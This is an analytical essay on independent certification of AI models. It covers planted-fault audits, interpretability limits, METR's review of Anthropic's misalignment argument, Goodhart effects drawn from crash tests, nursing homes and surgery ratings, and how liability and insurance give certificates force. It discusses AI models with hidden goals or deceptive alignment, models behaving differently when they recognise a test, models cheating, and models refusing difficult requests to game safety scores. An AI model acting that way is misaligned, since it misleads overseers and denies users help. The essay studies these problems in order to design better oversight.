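Both claims are narrow. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that responds to French text in one direction and computer code in the other could count as clean in both. A neuron that rarely contributes two concepts at once might still contribute different concepts at different times. Part of the dispute is therefore about what should count as one job.

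If Cammarata is right, certifiers could check each other's work more easily, because everyone who has the weights has the same neurons, while two certifiers who train their own sparse autoencoders can end up with different lists of features. But labeling every neuron would still not explain how thousands of them act together. Many neurons would also have no single main function. Llama 3.3 70B has about 2.3 million neurons of the relevant kind, so there would be about 230,000 such exceptions if the 90% figure held there.

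### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A team that finds a planted fault has shown that its method can work. But the value of certifying that a model has no such fault depends on how often the method would miss one.

Suppose a certifier examines *n* models, each with a planted fault, and catches every one. If its false-pass rate were really *f*, the chance of such a perfect record would be (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the certifier needs enough models to bring 0.99ⁿ under 0.05. The smallest number that does so is 299. Each miss raises the requirement:

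| Planted faults missed | Models needed to show a false-pass rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These figures assume that the models are independent examples of the faults that matter, which they rarely are. AuditBench's 56 models, for example, share 14 behaviours, and an investigator that can recognise a behaviour in one model will often recognise it in the others. A perfect score would show that the false-pass rate was below about 5% if all 56 models were independent, but only that it was below about 19% if they amounted to 14 independent examples.

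The cost could be high. If it cost $100,000 to plant a fault in one copy of a leading model and inspect that copy, 300 copies would cost $30 million. Certifiers could reduce the cost by sharing a set of open models with planted faults, but they would then have to show that a method that works on those models also works on commercial ones.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones, and AuditBench shows how much differences between faults can matter. In the easiest group of models, the tool that made models continue raw text caught 86.6% of the behaviours. A certifier that had practised only on that group would report a false-pass rate of about 13%. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The same certifier would therefore pass most of the faulty models in that group.

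A certifier also needs models without faults to measure its true-pass rate, and these are hard to obtain. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the existing quirks of the model they started from, so an investigator that reported a fault they hadn't planted might have been right. A certifier would have the same problem, because it can know what it added to a model but may not know everything that was already there.

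Suppose buyers think a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and an inspection passes 90% of models without one. If the inspection misses 42% of hidden goals, a pass lowers the buyers' estimate from 10% to about 5%. If it misses 1%, a pass lowers the estimate to about 0.1%. The first inspection is somewhat useful, but a buyer who read "no hidden goal found" on the certificate might easily mistake it for the second.

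### Proofs about what a model will do

A mathematical proof could cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 very small models to pick the largest of a few numbers, then proved a minimum accuracy for each model.

The simplest way to prove how a model behaves is to run it on every possible input. If a model receives four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and a computer can check them all. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but it becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A prompt of only ten tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰ possible versions.

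Interpretability can shorten the proof. These small models worked mainly by giving more weight to larger numbers and then copying the number with the most weight. Someone who knows this can check the difference in weight for each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers, and use the results to reason about all 16.8 million inputs at once. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of writing such proofs. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but proofs based on a more faithful understanding of the model guaranteed a higher one.

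The main obstacle was the part of the model's activity that the explanation left out. Suppose 100 small effects remain unexplained, and each could change the result by up to 0.1 in either direction. In practice they may mostly cancel. But unless more is known about them, a proof has to allow for the worst case, a combined change of 10, which could easily reverse the answer. In a larger network, such allowances can build up from layer to layer until the proof guarantees almost nothing.

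The models in that study had a single layer and several thousand weights, while commercial language models have billions. Researchers have since written similar proofs for small networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, but these are also toy models. The claims proved were also much easier to state exactly than a claim that a model is honest. A certifier could not offer buyers a proof of that kind today, though it might one day prove something about a small component, such as a filter with a narrow task.

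### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Developers already have to argue that their models are safe without such proofs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in general, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. One of its main claims is that severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". As support, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, training experiments it designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the models in question, and an assessment of the finished models.

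Several weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and passing each of three checks divides the odds of a fault by three. After all three, the chance falls to about 1%. But if all three checks would fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, they amount to little more than one check, and the chance falls only to about 8%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

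Three METR researchers examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

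How long a certificate should last depends partly on why the model was judged safe. If it was judged safe because it cannot do much harm, that judgement does not apply to a more capable replacement. Evidence that training reliably produces honest models might carry over to the next version, but METR did not find that evidence strong enough.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They did not inspect the model's weights or activations, so their review cannot show how much a full white-box audit would find. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text. Their criticism is more credible because Anthropic removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions during that process.

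### Claims a certificate could support now

A certifier could already report how a model behaves when it is less likely to treat the situation as a test. The certifier would run a behavioural test, use the model's internals to measure how often it treats the situation as a test, then suppress that awareness and run the test again. If a model cheated in 7% of ordinary runs and 34% of the altered ones, the certifier could apply its pass mark to the higher figure. But changing a model's activations can create faults as well as reveal them, as honesty steering did in AuditBench. The certifier should therefore repeat the test with unrelated changes of the same size to see whether they also make the model behave worse.

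Inspection can also support a claim about how well a particular detector catches a particular fault. A certificate might state that a probe caught all 59 planted examples of one kind of deception, wrongly flagged 3% of honest replies, and stayed below its alarm threshold throughout an examination of the model on sale. If the examples were independent, buyers could conclude with 95% confidence that the probe would miss fewer than 5% of similar cases. A bank that cared about that kind of deception could use this information, but would have no reason to conclude anything about other kinds.

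Inspection can also help check a repair. After an incident, a certifier could ask whether the developer had found the internal cause, whether removing it stopped the behaviour in the original situation and in close variants, and whether the updated model had acquired new problems. These questions are much narrower than whether the whole model is safe, and they match the work on causes that Lindsey now prioritises. Comparing a model's activations before and after an update may also help. In work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, an AI agent used such comparisons to infer the subject of a model's narrow extra training, and did significantly better than agents that relied on prompts. A certifier could use this method to look for changes the developer had not mentioned, although it may work less well after the broad training that produces a new commercial model.

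After an open-ended search, an honest certifier would report the effort made and the examiners' record. For example, the certificate might state that six specialists with white-box access for eight weeks found no serious hidden behaviour, and that the same team had found 20 of 30 behaviours planted in comparable models. Buyers would then know that the team misses about a third of such behaviours, give or take roughly 17 percentage points.

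Each of these claims applies only to the exact weights the certifier examined, and only if the developer did not train the model to pass the same detector. None of them would justify certifying a model as aligned or free of hidden goals. A certifier that wrote only "internals inspected" would encourage buyers to draw those conclusions.

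## When firms build to the test

Once a certificate is worth money, developers have a reason to get it as cheaply as possible. In the earlier example with a fairly accurate certifier, a pass added $80 million a year to a developer's revenue and safety cost $30 million. A safe model passed 90% of the time, so its developer could expect $42 million after paying for safety. An unsafe model passed 10% of the time, so its developer could expect $8 million. If spending $5 million to prepare an unsafe model for the certifier's particular test raised its chance of passing to 70%, the developer could expect $51 million, more than it would get by investing in safety. If many developers do this, buyers will trust the certificate less, and developers with safe models will lose money too.

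Brundage and colleagues list building to the test among the main risks to audit standards, under the name of Goodhart's law. When a measure becomes a target, people work on improving the measure rather than what it was supposed to indicate. How much harm this does depends on how closely the measure matches the real goal, and on whether firms put in extra effort to meet it or divert effort from other work.

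### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that rates cars in the United States, introduced its small overlap test in 2012. In the test, the outer quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if the car had clipped a tree or a pole. Such crashes bypass the main structure at the front of a typical car. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good".

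The institute ran this test only on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side tests of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. One would have been rated "good" on that side, three "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The RAV4's cabin caved in by up to 13 inches more than in the driver-side test, and a door came open. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identifies this kind of intrusion as the main reason for the lower ratings.

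Carmakers that improved only the driver's side weren't necessarily being cynical. Every car on the road has a driver but not always a passenger, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. Two of the seven SUVs looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off, but in crash tests the barrier pushed much further into the passenger's side. IIHS thinks their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on one side only. A visual inspection would have missed this difference, which is a good reason to keep behavioural tests alongside any inspection of a model's internals.

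Defenders of crash ratings can reply that the ratings made cars safer anyway. Drivers got better protection, and IIHS compared the two sides of the same cars, so its results don't suggest that passengers were worse off than before 2012. Manufacturers also responded when the institute began to rate the passenger's side in 2017. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable result on that side to win the institute's highest award (Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*). None of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure (The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers*, 2017). Those were a different type of car, so a later round of small SUVs is a fairer comparison. Five of the seven SUVs earned a good rating (Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*).

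These results still come from a test that manufacturers knew about in advance. But a crash test comes very close to measuring safety in real crashes, because a cabin that keeps its shape against a barrier will probably keep it against a tree. It is hard to build a car to pass such a test without making it safer in that kind of crash. A probe's reading of a model's activations is much less direct evidence of how the model will behave.

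IIHS also spot-checked two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, by running an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, on the passenger's side. Both did well. The institute wasn't surprised, because countries where people drive on the left run the same test on that side, and many manufacturers sell one design worldwide. AI certification could benefit from a similar overlap if large customers or governments required developers to pass several certifiers' tests, instead of letting them shop for a single certifier.

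### Better scores and worse care

In April 2002 the agency that runs Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in six states, and that November it extended the policy nationwide. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that homes improved on the aspects of care that the scores covered and got worse on others. Homes did not seem to have cut staff or other resources, so they had probably moved effort from unscored care to scored care. They had a commercial reason to, because demand became more sensitive to the published scores.

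Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* gives figures for the first few months. The share of residents with bladder or bowel problems, one of the published measures, fell by about one percentage point, or 22% of its average. But inspectors, who check roughly 190 aspects of each home, found 1.2 more violations per visit on average. The increase was mostly in residents' quality of life and the running of the home, which the scores left out. Unscored aspects of medical care barely changed, perhaps because work on the scored aspects also improved them. Non-profit homes responded the same way as commercial ones, so a charitable mission might not keep an AI developer from doing the same. Lu cautions that care may not have got worse overall, since the published measures may have been the ones that mattered most to residents' health.

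Suppose an AI developer has 32 safety researchers. Half work on a risk that the certifier tests, such as models lying to users, and the other half work on a risk that it doesn't test. If each team reduces risk in proportion to the square root of its size, the total benefit is 4 + 4 = 8. If the developer moves nine people to the tested risk, its score on the certifier's test rises by a quarter, but the total benefit falls to about 5 + 2.6 = 7.6. If it hires nine new people for the tested risk instead, the total rises to 5 + 4 = 9. A certificate is therefore less likely to do harm if it brings in enough revenue to pay for new safety work.

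Some nursing homes have improved their published safety records by underreporting falls rather than preventing them. Homes report their residents' serious falls, and Medicare publishes the rates. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) compared these reports with falls that had put residents in hospital and found that homes had left out 43% of them (*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025). It also found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report a fall, so families who relied on these rates may have chosen the homes with the least complete reports. An AI certificate based on developers' own incident reports could similarly reward developers for not reporting incidents.

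### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery, an operation that reroutes blood around blocked heart arteries. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew more about each patient than the statisticians did. Surgeons could therefore lower their rates by operating better or by turning away patients who were likely to die.

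*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compares these two states with the rest of the country, using records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. It measures how ill patients had been by the time and money hospitals had spent on them in the previous year. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were 3.74% to 5.30% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict. The same was not true of heart attack patients in general, whom hospitals cannot easily turn away. In an earlier survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

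Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of roughly 9%. Yet results for bypass patients alone looked better, because the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point compared with the trend elsewhere. Dranove and colleagues attribute that fall to the change in who had the operation. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026), a more recent review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, concludes that publishing results seems to have modestly improved some outcomes but may also lead surgeons to avoid high-risk patients.

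Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit, as the sickest patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, where care was probably better. Their study covers only the first few years, and surgeons may have improved later. The researchers suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, not just those who have a particular operation, because doctors would then gain less by refusing difficult cases.

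AI developers, too, could improve their scores by having their models refuse difficult cases. If a certifier counted only harmful answers to medical questions, a model that refused every serious medical question would get a perfect score. People with those questions might then turn to an uncertified model. Following Dranove and colleagues' suggestion, the certifier should judge the model on all the requests users bring to it, including those it refuses.

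### Tests that developers cannot prepare for

Inspecting a model's internals doesn't stop firms from building to the test, because a model trained against an inspection signal may satisfy it without being safer. A certifier therefore has to protect its inspection tools as well as its test questions.

IIHS tests roof strength on either the driver's or the passenger's side, chosen at random, so manufacturers have to reinforce both, as Mays explained on the car-shopping site Cars.com. An AI certifier could similarly publish a list of 20 kinds of fault and test each model for five of them, chosen at random. A developer that neglected one of the 20 would have a 25% chance of facing a test for it. If the test always caught the fault and a pass was worth $80 million, neglect would cost the developer an expected $20 million, so fixing the fault would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. But a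 pass would give buyers direct evidence about only five of the 20 faults.

The certifier can also keep the individual tests secret and replace them regularly. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments where auditors can test a model without the developer watching. Developers would promise not to view, keep or train on the auditors' questions or the model's answers without permission. To check whether developers kept this promise, auditors could add distinctive marker text to the tests and later test whether a new model had learned it.

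Keeping inspection tools out of training is harder, because many developers do their own interpretability research and may want to use it to improve their models. A certifier could let them use some tools and reserve others for the examination. It could also require developers to disclose which internal signals influenced training, and give those signals less weight. A developer whose model fails needs to know what to fix, but detailed feedback makes the next examination easier to prepare for. The certifier might say, for example, that the model deceived users in customer service tasks, without revealing which conversations or internal signals showed this. Limiting how often developers can resubmit a model would also make the examination harder to prepare for.

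Surprise checks address a different problem, which is that firms may behave well only while an inspector is present. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, studied daily staffing at almost all American nursing homes. Around the yearly inspection, homes raised nurses' hours by up to 10.2 a day and nurse assistants' by up to 6.6, and admitted up to 9% fewer patients. Nearly all of these changes ended the day after the inspectors finished. The inspections are officially unannounced, but anecdotes suggest that homes sometimes know when one is coming.

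The ratings still contained useful information. Chen and Dillender estimate that staying in a home with an above-average inspection rating lowered a patient's chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points. The ratings predicted deaths better among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection. If every firm temporarily improves by a similar amount for its inspection, buyers can still learn which firms are better than others. But they can't learn whether any firm meets a fixed standard, which is a serious problem for a pass-or-fail certificate.

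An AI certifier could surprise a developer more easily than an inspector can surprise a nursing home, by opening ordinary customer accounts and sending tests at random times, mixed in with normal use. Surprise inspections of a model's internals are harder because the developer has to provide access. A contract could let the certifier demand, without notice, the exact weights and settings in use at that moment. The certifier would then need to confirm that this copy gives the same answers as the public service.

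### What secrecy costs

Secret tests make it harder for outsiders to check the certifier. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but make an exception for techniques unique to one auditor. A lenient certifier could use that exception to hide an easy test. Buyers would also be unable to tell how hard the test was, which is the problem Harbaugh and colleagues describe.

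A certifier could keep its tests secret from developers and the public but still let an accreditor check them. Before an examination, it could give the accreditor a sealed record of its questions, methods and pass mark, so that the certifier could not change them after seeing the results. The accreditor could also repeat some of the tests in private. The certifier could publish its general aims and measured error rates straight away, and the tests once it had retired them. Tests that contain dangerous information, as some questions about biological weapons do, would have to stay secret permanently.

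Developers also need protection from a certifier's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let them correct factual errors and respond to draft findings. They would also keep a record of developers' objections so readers can see whether pressure from developers changed the findings.

### When a certificate should lapse

A test result applies to a model with particular weights, instructions and tools, and a developer can change any of these after the test. Further training alters the weights, and a probe that worked on the old activations may miss lies or raise false alarms on the new ones. Instructions can matter just as much. In peralice's experiment, a single line of instructions cut Fable 5.2's cheating, so deleting that line would presumably increase it. New tools can make a model's mistakes more harmful even if its judgement stays the same. For example, an agent that might misreport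 an invoice could send money to the wrong account once it can make payments.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and define which changes require a new examination. After such a change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until it had reviewed the model. Similarly, in aviation, a company must apply to amend its approval if a change in its operations means it no longer meets the terms.

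Business customers often write their own instructions and connect their own tools, so the developer may not know when a model is no longer running under the conditions it was certified for. The certifier could test a range of typical setups and publish the limits of that range. A bank could then see that the certificate covered an agent that reads customer records, but not one that also approves loans.

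A rule that cancels certificates too easily could make models less safe. If every change required an expensive examination, a developer that discovered a security hole might delay fixing it. The certifier could keep a certificate valid for a few weeks after an urgent fix if the developer reported the change and the model passed a short set of tests.

### Retesting after a change or every quarter

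Quarterly retesting is easy to plan and enforce, and AIUC-1 already requires sellers to repeat its tests regularly. But if a developer releases a materially different version every month, a quarterly test covers the version in use for only one month in three. Retesting after each change closes this gap, but it requires someone to notice the change and decide whether it matters. Developers will be tempted to call their changes minor, so the certifier also needs a way to detect unreported changes.

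Automated tests could do part of this work, although they need many runs to detect rare faults. Suppose a certified agent took forbidden actions in 1% of runs. The certifier would need about 1,200 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting that an update had doubled this rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% equally reliably would take about 12,000 runs. A certifier that ran such a test every week would get two or three false alarms a year from an agent that had not changed, so an alarm should lead to a closer examination rather than automatic loss of the certificate.

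Cost also limits how often a certifier can do the full examination. At $500,000 each, monthly examinations would cost $6 million a year and quarterly ones $2 million. A developer with $50 million in revenue would earn $3.5 million from a 7% certification premium, less than the cost of monthly examinations. One full examination a year and a $20,000 automated check each month would cost $740,000. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes a few weeks, and the developer may have released another version by then.

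Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review a company's management and security once or twice a year. New training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review, and automated monitoring would track the model's behaviour and settings continuously. To inspect internals, the certifier would need access to each major new version and time to remeasure its tools' error rates before relying on them.

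Buyers would need to know when a certificate's status changes, since a website can still display a badge after the examination behind it no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body keep a public online record of each company's latest audit conclusions. If that record also listed certified versions and settings, a customer's software could check it automatically and warn the customer when the model in use no longer matched a certified version and its settings.

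## What gives a certificate force: liability, insurance and procurement

Customers who check a certificate are mostly protecting themselves. In the earlier example of a $1 billion accident, 95% of the damage fell on people who weren't the developer's customers, so the developer needed a reason besides customer demand to prevent it. Several older certification marks gained influence when an insurer, a government or a court gave firms such a reason.

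### Older marks with outside backing

In the 1890s electric wiring was new, and fire insurers paid for the buildings it burned down. In 1894 they backed a testing laboratory in Chicago, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, tells this history in his AI Frontiers essay against letting AI developers hire their own certifiers. He argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to the insurers, because its mistakes cost them money.

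Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to draft safety codes. These codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, most states and cities do adopt them, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices based on the grade.

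Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which looks like the conflict of interest that ruined other marks. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a faulty heater can also burn down the flat next door, and American workplace rules require employers to use approved equipment for many electrical purposes.

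Accreditation in mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer, needed a law to give it force. In 1987 the American College of Radiology, a professional association, began a voluntary accreditation programme. Clinics submitted patients' X-rays for expert review, along with an image of a "phantom", a block containing artificial fibres, specks and lumps that a good machine should reveal. The phantom served the same purpose as a fault planted in an AI model, because the examiners knew what they should see.

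Only some clinics joined the college's voluntary programme. Patients could hardly judge the quality of an X-ray, and a missed tumour might go unnoticed for years, so a clinic probably lost little business by staying out. But the programme had tested a standard that Congress could impose, and the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 made accreditation compulsory. Since October 1994 a clinic has needed a federal certificate to operate lawfully. The college went on accrediting clinics under the law.

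Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic computer security, relies on government contracts to attract firms. The government launched it in 2014 and soon required it from suppliers bidding for certain contracts that involve sensitive or personal information. It covers five kinds of protection, including firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on who can use administrator accounts. An assessor reviews a firm's answers to a questionnaire for the basic certificate, and also tests the firm's systems for Cyber Essentials Plus. Despite the contract requirement, only a few per cent of British businesses hold either certificate.

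The British government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims, but that may be because careful firms are the ones that join the scheme. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 1,000 firms and careless firms make 20. If only careful firms join and 60% of the firms outside the scheme are careless, the firms outside will average 12.4 claims per 1,000. Members will then make 92% fewer claims even if the scheme has not changed their behaviour.

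The protections probably help, since they block common methods of attack, but the claims figure can't show how much. An insurer can use a certificate to set prices even if it only identifies careful firms, but a government that wants fewer successful attacks needs to know how much the protections themselves help.

### What a certificate is worth in court

Under American law, a company that harms someone through carelessness may have to pay damages. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, which may be more than most companies do. In 1932 an appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Radios were not yet standard on tugs. Similarly, a voluntary AI standard could already count against a developer that ignores it, and a certificate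 could help a developer show that it took reasonable care.

Connecticut has written a benefit of this kind into law. Its pilot scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs) runs from October 2027 to March 2031. According to the bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a developer sued over an injury or damaged property can present its certificate as evidence if the harm falls within what the state approved the IVO to check. The developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. It also cannot use the certificate against the state's attorney general or a state agency.

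These conditions address some of the weaknesses of older marks. A developer that got its certificate by hiding bad test results could not rely on it. The state can also remove an IVO if a certified model causes harm that exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. However, each IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, and a jury may struggle to tell a demanding examination from an easy one. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot begins. Lawsuits often take longer than that, so the evaluation may come before any court has considered a certificate.

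California considered a much stronger benefit. Under an earlier version of its bill SB 813, certification could have protected developers from liability through a legal presumption in their favour, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. An injured person could still have rebutted the presumption and won by proving that the developer had been careless.

By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption, which is absent from the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill lacked clear incentives. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, also opposed it.

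Weil wrote in July that SB 813 had failed, but the governor signed a weaker version on 9 September.

Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a model was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm the model caused. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and the state has until 2028 to decide who qualifies as one. An IVO may take money from a company it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the result. The company therefore cannot pay a bonus for a pass, but the IVO may still hope to be hired again.

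### Rewarding the certificate whether or not it is right

*Liability for misuse of models* describes a proposal by Dean Ball, a policy writer, to let AI developers opt in to a standard set by a government-licensed private body. Nobody could sue a developer that met the standard over customers' misuse of its models. A developer would need to meet only one such standard, so it could look for the easiest.

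A shield gives developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme, but its effect on safety depends on how often the certifier is wrong. In the accident example, $30 million of safety work lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by five percentage points. If the chance falls from 6% to 1% and courts make the developer pay for all the damage, the developer's expected yearly bill falls from $60 million to $10 million, so liability alone creates a $50 million incentive to do the work. The table shows how legal protection for certified developers changes that incentive if the certifier passes 90% of safe models.

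| Unsafe models that pass | Incentive if a certificate has no legal effect | If it halves the expected damages | If it is a full shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $51.5 million | $53 million |
| 60% | $50 million | $36.5 million | $23 million |
| 90% | $50 million | $27.5 million | $5 million |

If the certifier is accurate, a liability shield slightly strengthens the incentive to do safety work, because unsafe developers rarely get one. If the certifier has a false-pass rate of 60%, a full shield weakens the incentive so much that the developer skips safety work it would have done if certificates had no legal effect. The best tool in the AuditBench experiment missed 42% of hidden behaviours. A shield based on an inspection with that miss rate would leave an incentive of about $34 million, barely more than the safety work costs.

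A bad certificate can lose its value as buyers learn to distrust it, but a liability shield keeps its value until lawmakers change it. Weil adds that liability encourages a developer to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost, whereas a shield encourages it to do only what earns the shield. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

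Connecticut's approach is safer because a certificate is only evidence, and the injured person can argue that the examination was poor. That makes the certificate less valuable to developers, so fewer may apply.

### Governments as buyers

Connecticut also has rules on what AI its own agencies can buy. Under the bill described in the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an agency can buy an AI system only if the system's use meets standards set by two state departments. The agency must also publish an assessment of the system's likely effects at least 60 days before using it. The rules don't mention an outside certificate, though the departments could presumably add one to their standards.

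*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests that the federal government give companies that lead on safety priority in its purchasing, access to government data and faster security clearances. It also proposes a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for customers who use certified AI. The certificate would cover properties that the market may not reward, including the interpretability of a model's core reasoning and its resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well to conceal a different aim.

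If customers spent $5 billion a year on a developer's models, a 10% credit would be worth $500 million a year. If the developer captured all of this through higher prices, a certifier that passed 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones would create a reward of $400 million a year for being safe. Unlike the ordinary certification premium, this reward would not shrink as more models became safe, because it would not depend on what customers concluded from a pass.

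For the same reason, the government would keep paying the credit even if the certificate became meaningless. If a certifier passed every model, taxpayers would pay the full $500 million and the credit would create no incentive for safety. No certifier can yet establish that a model is free of deceptive alignment, so a credit that required such proof would probably reward something else. The government could start with narrower claims, such as how often a model cheats when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested.

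Arbel also favours public recognition and cites a federal workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. This figure has the same weakness as the one for Cyber Essentials, because safer employers may be more likely to join.

### Insurers that withdraw and insurers that inspect

Most existing business policies were written before generative AI became common and don't exclude it, so they probably cover many losses it causes. But CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. A blanket exclusion does little to reward safety, because companies lose cover however carefully they use AI.

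A few insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* explains how insurance can reward safety. Corporate customers want their AI suppliers to be insured, and insurers want the suppliers to have safeguards, so a supplier needs the safeguards to win the contract. CSIS's list of specialist insurers includes the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents.

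These policies are small. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay a single $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

Low coverage limits also reduce what an insurer would pay to have someone inspect a model's internals. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $300 million and thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden fault. The yearly chance of a full claim is 1% without the fault and 11% with it, so the insurer expects to pay $6 million a year in claims. If the model passes an inspection that misses 42% of faults and passes 90% of sound models, expected claims fall to about $4.5 million a year.

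The insurer could therefore offer a discount of up to $1.5 million for a pass. That might cover one of the $1 million audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, but not their full white-box audit, which costs several million dollars a year. With a $50 million limit, the discount would be only about $250,000, less than the cost of their cheapest audit. Better inspection tools could raise that discount, but even a perfect inspection would not justify more than $500,000 at that limit.

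### Putting an insurer in the certifier's place

Weil proposes requiring developers of the most advanced AI to carry liability insurance. An insurer would then do much of what an IVO does under the FRONTIER Act. It could hire the same experts or pay an independent firm to examine the developer. Unlike an IVO, the insurer would have to pay claims if it underestimated the risk. It could also lose the developer to a cheaper rival if it overestimated the risk.

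The insurer would renew the policy each year and could make cover conditional on safety improvements. A new training run, a release of the weights or an unexpected new ability would trigger another assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge which models are safe. Insurers would charge more for a model they couldn't assess, so developers would have a financial reason to allow inspection.

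Insurers have other ways to reduce their losses. The Institute for Law & AI gives examples from car insurance, including safety training, devices that monitor driving, and research into better headlights. Car insurance also offers some support for Weil's claim that compulsory cover can protect third parties. Nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against harm to others, and insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which now rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

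Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it. An insurer can protect itself by raising prices, lowering limits or adding exclusions, which may be cheaper than finding out how safe a customer is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses this problem. Its author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from more demand for AI insurance.

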